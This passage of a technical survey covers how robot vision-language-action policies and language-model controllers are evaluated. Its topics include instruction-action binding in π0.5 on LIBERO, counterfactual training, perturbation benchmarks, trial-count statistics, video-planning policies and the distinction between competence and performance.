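The 69% figure depends on the mix of probes. In two kinds of probe, a small shift of the target and a reworded location, a familiar behaviour can be correct. Without them, the share rises to 87% of 291 runs. GR00T-N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same 381 probes, though it collapsed more often, in 13%.

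The Object probes test separately whether the robot chooses the right object and whether it can reach it. In one, the researchers swapped the named object with another and kept the instruction the same. In 25 of 30 runs, the robot went to the named object's old location and picked up the object that was there. In another, they moved the target 10 centimetres, and the robot found it in 25 of 30 runs.

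The experimenters then combined the two changes, putting the wrong object in the familiar place and shifting it by 10 centimetres. In all nine runs, the robot adjusted its reach and picked up the wrong object. A robot replaying fixed coordinates would have missed it, and one matching the object's name to the camera image would have reached elsewhere. The policy evidently used the camera to guide its hand, but not to check which object it was reaching for. Nine runs is a small sample, but the 95% interval for the rate of this behaviour still starts at 70%.

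### Does the policy ignore language?

The Goal suite gives the clearest evidence because all ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that ignored language would have no reason to switch tasks when only the words changed. In 44 of 120 Goal probes, π0.5 carried out a different task that it had learned in training, so the words clearly had an effect but led to the wrong familiar movement. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, this happened in 21 of 30 runs.

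Chen and colleagues then examined π0.5's internal state. A vision-language model produces this state from the camera images and the instruction, and a separate component uses it to generate movements. For 45 runs in which the robot had switched to another familiar task, they compared this state with the states that each of the ten training instructions produced for the same image. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match came from the instruction for the task the robot carried out. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs.

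This match is only a correlation, so they also replaced the state. While the robot worked on one Object task, they overwrote the state at every step with one computed from another task's instruction and first image. They did this four times for each of the 50 possible pairs of tasks. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with 0 of 200 when they kept the original task's state. With GR00T-N1.7, the arm ended nearer the other task's object in 121 of 200 runs.

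This shows that the state influences where the arm goes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the replacement state included another task's image. That image also never updated, which probably explains why no run completed the new task. Two other experiments changed only the words. In one, π0.5's next movements shifted more towards the inserted task's demonstrations than towards those of other tasks. The other used recorded images from a real arm. Swapping the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three-quarters of 48 cases, while swapping the visual part did so in about a fifth.

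Chen and colleagues call the fault instruction-action binding, meaning that the policy uses the instruction to select a familiar movement and then uses vision to adjust it to the scene. This resembles Sourbut's guess that a task's signature activates a stored skill in Gato, though the experiments don't establish that π0.5 stores its skills separately.

Not all robot policies ignore language, and the right repair depends on whether they do. If a policy ignores its instructions, making it more sensitive to words should help. A policy with instruction-action binding is already sensitive to words, and needs to learn that the same words can require different movements. Some policies may ignore language, and OpenVLA-OFT's results with blank instructions on the Object suite are consistent with that.

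### Why narrow demonstrations permit the fault

In the LIBERO training data, the instruction ℓ almost always identifies the task T, so the conditional entropy H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0. The demonstrations of each task also follow similar paths. A policy can therefore predict the recorded movement from the instruction without locating the named object.

The training method doesn't prevent this. Both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 use flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into a movement. Training mixes noise a₀ with a recorded movement a:

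aₜ = (1 − t) · a₀ + t · a

The network sees the mixture aₜ, the mixing level t, the scene and the instruction, and has to predict the difference a − a₀. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the average difference given everything it sees:

v\* = E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ]

If the instruction nearly determines the movement a, leaving out the scene hardly changes this average. A network that chooses the movement from the instruction alone then has almost the same loss as one that finds the object, just as a rule that identifies cows by the grass does as well as the right rule on photographs of pastures.

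More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from 25% to 100% of the original set, π0.5's score on the swapped-positions test in the Object suite fell from 39.6% to 23.8%, and its scores in the other suites barely changed. They trained only one model for each amount of data, so the fall may be due to chance. Further training by trial and error also made little difference, with the ordinary model staying within 4 points of its earlier score on every counterfactual test. The reward came from the training scenes, where the familiar movement already succeeds.

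Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *PerturBot* with an example about verbs. If a robot has pushed other objects but only ever picked up the bowl, it may grasp the bowl when asked to push it. In their notation, the trouble is that

I(d; e | s) ≈ 0

Here d is the decision, e is the evidence that should determine it (the verb), and s is the shortcut (the noun). The formula means that once the noun is known, the verb adds almost no information about what the demonstrator did. Only new examples in which the verb and the noun point to different actions can change that.

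### The same instruction in different scenes

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, which adds altered copies of demonstrations to the training data. They mirrored or shifted the objects in a LIBERO scene, transformed the recorded path to match, replayed it in the simulator and kept the runs that succeeded. The same instruction now went with reaches to the left and to the right, so the policy had to use the scene to choose between them. During training, they put each demonstration and its altered counterpart in the same weight update.

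π0.5's average success on swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%, over three training runs of each version. Most of the gain came from the new data, and the pairing added 2 to 5 points in three of the four suites. On changed tasks, the average rose only from 21% to 28%.

In the first attempt on the Object suite, mirroring the scenes from front to back cut success on familiar tasks from 94% to 24%. The required movement had changed, but the main landmarks stayed in nearly the same parts of the camera image, so the policy was being trained on two different actions for what looked like the same scene. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, restored performance. New examples therefore need to require a different action and make that difference visible in the image.

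The test on a real arm is the most convincing, because it held the number of demonstrations fixed. The researchers placed four objects and a box on a table and collected 400 demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand. One model learned from a single layout, with 100 demonstrations per object. The others learned from four mirrored layouts, with 25 per object in each. With the objects in positions that no model had trained on, the results were:

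| Training | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 3 of 40 | 3% to 20% |
| Four layouts | 30 of 40 | 60% to 86% |
| Four layouts, with pairing | 35 of 40 | 74% to 95% |

The benefit of varied layouts is far too large to be chance, but the extra benefit of pairing could be chance, since the interval for the difference between 30 and 35 is about −5 to +29 points. Simulation results on CALVIN, another benchmark, support pairing somewhat better. Its original demonstrations already show the same instructions in different scenes, and pairing them raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76% without new data, though each version was trained only once.

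Retraining changed only the behaviour that the new data covered. When an instruction named a new destination in a Spatial scene, π0.5 completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs before retraining and in 3 afterwards. When the instruction named a new object, the model usually picked up the bowl both before and after retraining. Every Spatial instruction in the training data mentions the bowl, so the model could learn those tasks while ignoring the word. Over all 381 probes, the retrained model still followed familiar behaviour 47% of the time.

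### Paraphrases in another benchmark

π0.5 handled LIBERO's paraphrases almost perfectly, but it did much worse in *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for one or two arms, and the researchers trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task. They compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy that they trained from scratch, over 200 runs for each task and change.

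For two-armed tasks, π0.5's success fell by these amounts relative to its normal level:

| Instruction | Relative fall |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 64% |
| None | 72% |
| From another task | 88% |
| Random words | 91% |

ACT's success changed by less than 1% with paraphrases and hardly at all with the other three. Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores the instruction, which is the most plausible explanation. A table of robustness scores would make ACT look like the better policy for handling language.

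If a robot is given an instruction from another task but is still scored on completing the original one, a policy that follows instructions should score near zero. The drop in π0.5's score is therefore partly a good sign, though it doesn't show that the robot attempted the new task.

The two paraphrase results show that robustness to rewording depends more on the particular trained policy and its data than on which model it is based on. The Colosseum V2 version of π0.5 completed only 12.6% of two-armed tasks even without any changes, compared with 96% of familiar tasks on LIBERO, so its relative falls are measured against the minority of runs that normally succeed.

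### Several changes at once

Real kitchens differ from training scenes in many ways at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, such as a new camera angle and sensor noise, over 2,000 runs per pair. They asked whether the combined effect was worse than the separate effects would predict. Their measure is negative exactly when

(success with both) × (success with neither) < (success with the first) × (success with the second)

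If a policy succeeds 95% of the time normally, 60% with a new camera angle and 80% with noise, the separate effects predict about 51% success with both changes (0.60 × 0.80 / 0.95). For the pairs of changes tested, actual success was consistently lower than predictions made this way, so testing one change at a time makes a policy look more robust than it is.

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with up to eight changes at once. They scored how much of its normal success each model kept, with 100 meaning no loss. The average score was 16.5 with two changes, 8.5 with four and 2.9 with eight.

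These figures describe hard cases. The researchers chose the combinations because two reference models did much worse on them, and the average model completed only 22% of the unaltered tasks, so there was little success to lose. The changes were all nuisances, such as different lighting, a larger object or noise in the motor commands. The results show how fragile execution is, but not whether a model can choose a different action when the instruction requires one.

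Results on the unaltered tasks are another reason to be cautious about LIBERO scores. SimpleVLA-RL, which reportedly scored 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% on VLA-GAUGE. The 12 models averaged 33% on new tasks similar to LIBERO's and 7% on less similar ones.

Training π0.5 on combined changes helped more than training it on single ones. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on combinations, the share of its success that it kept under one combination of four changes rose by 31.8 points. Fine-tuning on the single changes in LIBERO-Plus raised that share by 10.9 points, even though that dataset had more successful demonstrations. The test began from only 11 held-out scenarios, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

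### A test with two scenes and two instructions

The smallest useful test of instruction following has four conditions. Suppose a policy has learned to pick up a cup on the left and a bowl on the right, each on request. The tester asks for each object in the original layout and again with the two objects swapped. Different faults then produce different patterns:

| Policy | Original, "cup" | Original, "bowl" | Swapped, "cup" | Swapped, "bowl" |
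|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Always reaches left | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Always takes the cup | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Repeats the movement learned for each instruction | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

The three faulty policies all score 50%, so the total can't tell them apart. The last one would also score 100% on an ordinary test, which uses only the original layout. A full procedure adds some checks around these four conditions:

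1. Record the exact text that reaches the policy, and run a scripted program on the same tasks to confirm that they are possible.
2. Test the familiar tasks first. A policy that can't lift the cup in its training scene will fail every later test for an uninteresting reason.
3. Run nuisance changes, such as paraphrases and new colours, and report them separately from counterfactual ones.
4. Run the four conditions, then repeat the swapped ones with both objects moved by 10 centimetres. This shows whether the robot is tracking an object or replaying coordinates.
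5. Blank out the instruction, and separately the cameras. In LIBERO-Plus, success fell almost to zero with all cameras black, but policies with a camera on the wrist kept 43% to 67% when only the room camera was black.
6. Label what the robot did in each failed run: the original task, another familiar task, a mixture or nothing coherent. Have a second person label a sample without seeing the first person's labels.
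7. Fix the number of trials in advance, mix the conditions in random order and report every trial.

Robot trials are slow, and PerturBot includes a cheaper check that needs no robot. It compares the movements a policy predicts before and after an edit to its input. R is the size of the response to edits that should change nothing, and S is the share of the required change that the policy makes when an edit does call for one. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is

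2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores the instruction has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. An ordinary fine-tuned π0.5 scored 0.24 on language edits and completed 42% of 50 real tasks. After training with added distractors, fuller instructions and relabelled failures, it scored 0.57 and completed 84%. The score is useful for comparing versions during training, but it can't replace running the policy. Reed and colleagues found that Gato's accuracy in predicting recorded actions was a poor indicator of its success on held-out tasks.

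### How many trials

Many robot results rest on ten trials per condition. The Wilson interval, a standard method for success rates, gives the range of true rates compatible with a result:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an observed rate of 80%, the ranges are:

| Result | Compatible true rate |
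|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% |

The range of 44% to 97% given earlier for 8 out of 10 comes from a more cautious method. By either method, ten trials can't distinguish a policy that fails half the time from one that almost always works. Ten trials are enough to detect very large effects, since the range for 0 out of 10 is 0% to 28% and the range for 10 out of 10 is 72% to 100%, which don't overlap.

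The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs often aren't. The state-replacement experiment ran each of 50 task pairs four times, and in 46 of the pairs all four runs had the same outcome. The 200 runs therefore provide little more information than 50 would. A tester with time for 40 trials will usually learn more from trying 20 arrangements twice each than from trying four arrangements ten times each.

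The interval also applies only to the trained copy that was tested. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 three times, changing only the random seed, and its success rates on changed Spatial tasks were 21.8%, 28.8% and 15.6%, each over 500 trials. Comparing training methods therefore requires training several copies with each method, however many trials each copy gets.

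## Robots on tasks they were never shown

A policy that ties each instruction to one familiar movement, as π0.5 often did on LIBERO, fails when a task needs a movement that its demonstrations never included. Robot recordings are scarce compared with text, pictures and video from the web, so developers have tried to get the missing knowledge from models trained on web data. Some build policies on video-generation models, and others let a general-purpose language model control the robot.

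### Generating a video of the task and copying it

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, further trained a video generator on 1.4 million short clips of people and robots handling objects. Their system controls a robot in four steps:

1. Given a photograph of the scene and an instruction, the model generates a three-second video of a hand doing the task.
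2. Other software estimates the hand's pose in each frame and its position in space.
3. A further program converts the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand, and works out how the arm must move to take the wrist along the same path.
4. The robot carries out the whole movement without using the camera to correct it.

To test the videos, the researchers asked outside volunteers to photograph everyday scenes and propose tasks, such as flushing a toilet or tearing tape. A separate group cut about 200 proposals to 100, removing poor submissions and simple tabletop tasks that robot datasets already cover. Annotators then judged four videos per task. The hand touched the right object in the right place in 87.3% of the videos, and the last frame showed the right result in 63.2%. The whole action was complete and plausible in 59.3%, and free of visible physical errors in 44.0%. The largest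 drop came after the hand reached the right object.

On a real robot with a five-fingered hand, the system succeeded in 34 of 60 runs across eight tasks, including opening a door (6 of 10), scooping coffee beans (3 of 5) and tearing off tape (2 of 5). With a simple gripper, it succeeded in 14 of 40 runs on four basic tasks, compared with 5 for π0 and none for OpenVLA. Those two policies can't control a five-fingered hand, so they couldn't be compared on the more unusual tasks. Generating one video takes several minutes, and an error in estimating the hand's pose can make a good plan fail.

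### Predicting video and actions together

Nvidia's DreamZero avoids the separate step of reading a hand's pose from the video. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, trained one network to produce the next 1.6 seconds of video and the matching motor commands. Leaving out the readings from the robot's joints, the idea is

p(video, actions | past images, instruction) = p(video | past images, instruction) × p(actions | past images, video)

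The video factor predicts what should happen next, and the action factor, which doesn't include the instruction, predicts which commands would make it happen. The commands that slide a gripper to the left are much the same for ironing a shirt as for wiping a table, so a robot that has only wiped tables may be able to iron if the predicted video is right. After each short movement, real camera images replace the predicted ones so that errors in the video don't build up.

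Ye and colleagues define a task as a combination of a movement and a type of object. Folding a black shirt counts as familiar if the training data include folding a red one, but folding socks is new because it needs different movements. On ten new tasks, including ironing, painting and untying shoelaces, DreamZero made 39.5% average progress over 80 runs, compared with 16.3% for the best conventional vision-language-action model. On familiar tasks with new objects in new places, the figures were 62.2% and 27.4%.

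Progress is a generous measure because it gives credit for part of a task. According to Ye and colleagues, the conventional models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which earned them points on tasks they never completed. A second set of tests, on a different arm, reported both progress and completed tasks for 20 verbs that were absent from the training data:

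| Policy | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 49% | 9 of 40 runs |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 5 of 40 runs |
| π0.5 | 33% | 3 of 40 runs |

DreamZero made clearly more progress, but its lead in completed tasks could be due to chance, and it left more than three-quarters of the runs unfinished.

Varied training data and a larger video model both improved performance on easy pick-and-place tasks. With 500 hours of recordings in each case, a version trained on diverse activities made 50% progress, compared with 33% for one trained on many repetitions of 70 tasks. A version whose video model had 5 billion weights made 21% progress, compared with 50% for the usual 14 billion, and its predicted videos more often contained things that weren't there.

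### When the demonstration is in the prompt

The largest reported gain comes from Zero-WAM, a policy of the same general type. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-WAM*, trained it on 43 tasks from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and tested it on seven others. They compared it with LingBot-VA, an existing video-predicting policy, and with WAN-Action, a basic version trained only on the 43 tasks. Each policy had 300 runs per task. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

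| New task | Zero-WAM | LingBot-VA | WAN-Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an empty cup | 84.9 | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| Open a microwave | 59.0 | 29.3 | 2.3 |
| Stamp with a seal | 47.0 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Place an object on a scale | 24.7 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Stack three blocks | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all seven | 46.95 | 17.45 | 10.98 |

Zero-WAM's prompt was a video of human hands doing the new task, which software had generated from recordings of robots. The policy received no robot commands for the task, but the video was a demonstration, so the test isn't zero-shot in the strict sense, although Zhou and colleagues call it that.

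A version that used only written instructions averaged 39.4%, beating LingBot-VA by 22 points, compared with 29.5 points for the full system. Zhou and colleagues credit this version's success mainly to limiting how many recordings of each task the model saw, so that a few heavily repeated tasks didn't dominate training. The video prompts matter more when there is less training. Without any pretraining on robot data, adding them raised the average from 11.0% to 36.4%.

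The model also had to learn to use the prompt. On familiar tasks, the last few camera images are usually enough to predict the next ones, so a network can score well in training while ignoring the human video, just as a driving network trained by imitation can copy its last action. To counter this, Zhou and colleagues also made the network predict images further ahead, which is harder to do from recent images alone. Without this, the average fell to 28.6%, below that of the version with no video prompt.

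On a real two-armed robot, Zero-WAM's advantage was less certain. It placed objects in containers in 16 of 30 trials, against 13 for LingBot-VA. Chance could easily explain that difference. When it had to move three objects in the order shown, it succeeded in 10 of 30 trials, against 3 for LingBot-VA. The researchers had first trained both policies on demonstrations of other combinations in the same families of tasks.

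For all of these systems, a "new" task is one that doesn't appear in the robot data. Ironing was new for DreamZero's robot, but its video model learned from web footage that probably includes plenty of ironing. This kind of transfer is useful, and the system is designed to achieve it, but it doesn't show that a policy can work out a movement that appears nowhere in its training.

### Failures that are visible in the video

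A policy that predicts video gives the tester a record of the planned movement, which other policies don't provide. When asked to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard, DreamZero generated a video in which the robot passed the marker from one hand to the other, and the real robot did the same. In another run, the robot should have opened an oven before picking up some bread. The video showed it taking the bread first, and the real robot then got stuck at the oven with the bread in its gripper.

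Ye and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures began in the video and that the arm followed the faulty plan closely. Testers can therefore use the video to sort failures. If it shows the wrong task, the fault is in following the instruction or planning the steps. If it shows the right task but the arm does something else, the fault is in turning images into commands. Without the video, an observer of the failed marker run would have seen only a robot competently handing over a pen.

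Training the model on more video can fix some of these plans. The researchers added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the ten new tasks, without robot commands, and average progress on them rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are about 8 and 10 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The nine tasks were also no longer unseen after this training.

### A language model at the controls

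General-purpose language models can interpret a photograph and make a plan, but they don't normally produce motor commands, so developers need another way to turn the plan into movement. *MotorMind* (Li, Song et al., 2026) describes several. In CaP-X, language models write Python programs that call functions for finding objects and moving the arm, then revise the programs after looking at the result. In VoLo and Harness VLA, a model plans the task and calls tools, one of which is a trained robot policy, and the system can often do no more than that policy can.

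MotorMind controls a robot arm without using a trained policy or writing code. Its model receives camera images and measurements of the gripper's position, and outputs small moves, such as 12 millimetres forward, a rotation by some angle, or closing the gripper. Ordinary control software turns each move into joint motion and reports how the arm actually moved. The same model also plans the subgoals, checks for mistakes during the movement and determines whether each subgoal is complete.

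Li and colleagues tested MotorMind on three suites of LIBERO-PRO, with the fairly small model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in control. For comparison, they ran a version of π0.5 that had been fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| | Original tasks | Reworded instruction | Changed objects | Changed positions | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 98.3 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
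| MotorMind | 66.7 | 58.3 | 46.7 | 51.7 | 58.3 |

π0.5 shows the pattern expected from instruction-action binding, with high scores until the right movement changes. Its 23.3% on changed tasks is also close to the 28% it averaged on these suites in the corrected LIBERO-PRO tests, so the earlier fault in the test code probably didn't affect this result. MotorMind is much less reliable on the original tasks but does about as well when the task changes. It has no demonstrated movement to fall back on. With 60 runs in each cell, its lead on changed tasks is far too large to be chance, though its lead on changed positions could be.

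Other systems that had no training on LIBERO did much worse. CaP-X reached 13.3% on the original tasks, and π0.5 without the fine-tuning scored zero. Some of those zeros may be due more to an unfamiliar arm and command format than to an inability to generalise. MotorMind's model was not trained on LIBERO's demonstrations, but Li and colleagues used questions based on them to decide how to build the system, so they knew what kind of test it would face.

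With a real robot arm, MotorMind put a cube, a piece of corn or a battery into a bowl or box in 95% of 120 trials. In half of the trials, a person moved or replaced things during the run. Small corrections work best on simple placements like these.

### Why MotorMind failed

The 240 questions that Li and colleagues wrote before building the system show where such a controller is weak. Each question gave a model one or two moments from a LIBERO recording and asked for the next type of move, whether the robot had made progress, or whether a subgoal was complete:

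| | Next move | Progress | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36% | 55% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 76% | 83% |

The progress and completion questions had only two possible answers, so Qwen's 55% on progress is hardly better than guessing. It also answered none of the 19 rotation questions correctly, whereas GPT-6 Astra got 12 right. But GPT-6 Astra took almost nine seconds per answer, while Qwen took about 0.3.

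The most common errors in the full runs were visual, such as choosing the wrong object or the wrong place to put it. The second most common error was marking the task complete when it wasn't, especially when the objects or the task had changed. The simulator or a human observer therefore needs to determine whether a run succeeded, without relying on the model's output.

Checking and revising the plan prevented many other failures. When Li and colleagues stopped MotorMind from replanning, success on the original tasks fell from 66.7% to 36.7%. Success was no higher with an hour per task than with five minutes. A stronger model may help more. With GPT-6 Sol in control, success rose to 83.3%, but the comparison appears to rest on one run of each of 30 tasks, so the gain would amount to about five more successes. Speed remains a serious weakness. MotorMind averaged nearly four minutes per original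 task, compared with six seconds for the fine-tuned π0.5.

### What a hint about the handles would show

Suppose a language model controls two robot arms that have to lift a heavy pot. The arms squeeze the sides, and the pot slips. The tester adds "use the handles" to the instruction, and the next attempt succeeds.

The successful run shows that the model can find the handles in the image and that the arms can lift the pot by them, so the original failure most likely came from choosing where to hold it. Because the hint made that choice for the model, the run shouldn't count as a success at the original task, and testers should report scores with and without hints separately.

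It would be wrong to conclude that the model didn't know what handles are for. It might answer correctly if asked in a separate conversation how to lift a full pot. In that case it had the knowledge but didn't apply it when choosing a movement, much as the language models in the test of definitions could explain a rhyme scheme and then break it. A few more runs would narrow down the cause:

- Repeat the original instruction several times, since the second attempt might have succeeded by luck.
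- Add a hint with no useful content, such as "lift the pot carefully", in case any extra wording helps.
- Give a bad hint, such as "lift it by the lid", to see whether the model follows advice that can't work.
- Ask for a laundry basket or a crate with handles, without a hint, to see whether the lesson carries over.

Hints like these are easy to overlook when they are part of the standard instructions. For the shoelace task, DreamZero was instructed to grasp the two loops and move both arms outward until the lace came undone. For ironing, it was instructed to grasp the iron and move it across the shirt. DreamZero still had to produce movements that its robot data lacked, which is difficult, but it didn't have to work out how a bow comes undone. A test with only the instruction "untie the shoelace" would measure both abilities, and the difference between the two scores would show how much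 the detailed instructions helped.

### Five practice runs on a humanoid

The broadest recent test of language models as controllers uses a simulated humanoid robot with two three-fingered hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes its ten tasks, from playing a melody on a toy piano to loading a dishwasher. The benchmarking firm had previewed a similar test with physical robot arms a month earlier, in October.

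Each model controlled the robot by running code. It had five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout, and different details such as another melody or chess puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

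Because the models practise first, the test isn't strictly zero-shot. Nobody demonstrated the tasks, but a model could learn by trial and error how hard to press a piano key and save a working program. The scores measure how well models learn a task from a little experience and then do it in a new room, which may matter more to someone buying a robot than zero-shot ability does. To measure zero-shot ability, a tester would also have to score the first practice episode, before the model had any notes.

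Performance varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of playing the piano, using an abacus and fitting a part to a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. If those walks all counted as full successes, these four tasks accounted for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six.

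The models did worst on household chores with awkward objects. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The instructions for these chores are no harder to understand than a chess puzzle, so the difficulty probably lies in handling the objects. Artificial Analysis also gives partial credit, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 71.0 out of 100, but the stricter count is more informative when a dish ends up on the floor.

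### How fast results are changing

Results from even the middle of 2026 may understate what robots can do now. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into a single rating. The company offers evaluations to developers, so it has a commercial interest in the attention its rankings attract. On its scale, the odds that one policy outscores another on the same benchmark are

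odds = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

By this measure, the leading policy's odds of beating a fixed rival rose more than ninefold in the three months to late November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot policy.

A ninefold rise in the odds of outscoring another policy doesn't mean nine times as many completed tasks. A policy that completes 12% of tasks on every benchmark would have very high odds against one that completes 10%, because it would always score higher. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

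Ratings have risen faster since September than over the past two years as a whole, but about three-quarters of the three-month gain came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which together added 281 points in eight days. Playground calculates that, at the pace since September, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. Three months of data with two large jumps are a weak basis for choosing between those forecasts. The best language model currently finishes one in ten of these tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

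Whether these results count as zero-shot depends on what caused the jumps. Among 21 language models, those better at coding were generally also better at controlling robots. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Playground believes that the companies have fine-tuned their newest models for robot use, though it says that public results can't confirm this. If it is right, a general-purpose model may already have been trained on the kinds of task in the benchmark, and testers would have to check for that as carefully as they would with any robot policy.

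## What a failure says about understanding

A caption score or success rate describes how a model did on one set of test items. Concluding that the model has or lacks a concept assumes that it would do about as well on other items of the same kind. It also assumes that the items test the concept, so that the model couldn't succeed without it or fail for an unrelated reason. Confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the items.

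### Three readings of one failure

In two failures described earlier, Gato and the robot policy π0.5 made different kinds of mistakes. Gato's caption for a photograph of a lone baseball pitcher mentioned a batter and a catcher who weren't in it. When π0.5 was told to fetch a named grocery item that had swapped places with another, it usually picked up the item that had taken its place.

| Reading | Gato's batter | π0.5's wrong item | Result that would favour this reading |
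|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is missing | "Batter" is only a word that goes with baseball scenes | The item's name isn't linked to its appearance | The model also fails when asked to point, to answer yes or no, or to choose between two photographs |
| The concept is present but not used here | The model can recognise batters, but its own earlier words outweigh the image | The model can find the item in the camera image, but the movement doesn't depend on this | The model succeeds on the same picture when asked directly |
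| The test measures something else | Random sampling happened to pick an unlikely word | The wrong instruction reached the policy | The failure disappears when the tester corrects the procedure |

With its faulty code, LIBERO-PRO is an example of a test that measured something else, but the fault didn't affect its tests with swapped items. Gato's thirty published captions are too few to distinguish between the three readings.

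A follow-up must not supply the answer, which the hint about the pot's handles did. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity avoid this problem, but their results are easy to overinterpret. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that the image encoders of two small models captured enough information to tell whether two circles overlapped, though the models often answered such questions wrongly. The encoder result doesn't show that the models have the concept "overlap", since the original image's pixels contain the same information.

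### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should apply this distinction to machines as they do to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so dropping toys may reflect only poor motor control. Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among people, still failed when a physical obstacle was removed. Researchers taught him sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent speech, but he didn't learn grammar.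 That was much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been.

Firestone proposed three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network mislabel it, though people don't notice them. When researchers looked for changes that would fool networks viewing the image through a model of the human retina, the altered cats began to look like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
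- Give people the machine's limits. Networks had labelled meaningless patterns with names such as "crossword puzzle", but they could choose only from a fixed list. People choosing from labels on that list agreed with the networks more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed the data differently and still found agreement above chance.
- Adapt the task to each. People recognise an object from ever smaller crops until their accuracy suddenly collapses, whereas networks seemed to decline gradually. The crops had been ones that suited people. With crops selected for networks, their accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

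Some failures remain under fair conditions. Nine convolutional networks scored at or near chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. An inability to make out the shapes couldn't explain this, nor could the choice of labels, since there were only two. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone concluded that this difference was probably deep, at least for networks of that design.

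To match π0.5's test, researchers could teach people an invented word for a grocery item that was always in the same place, then swap it with another item. Some people might reach for the old place, because the lessons never showed whether the word named the item or its position. That would make the policy's error look less strange, but it wouldn't excuse it entirely, since π0.5 builds on a vision-language model that had already learned English.

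### When a failure can be excused

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers often use the distinction to discount a model's successes but seldom its failures. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability:

- Extra demands in the task. Language models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English than when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. In another study, people had received training on deeply nested sentences while the models had no examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.
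- Too little computation. An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about needing larger jars because "the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.
- Interference. Small networks learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers they had memorised earlier still disrupted it.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability because its method differs from people's. They judge a method by how general it is. An unfamiliar procedure that works for new numbers counts as competence at addition, while a memorised table of sums does not.

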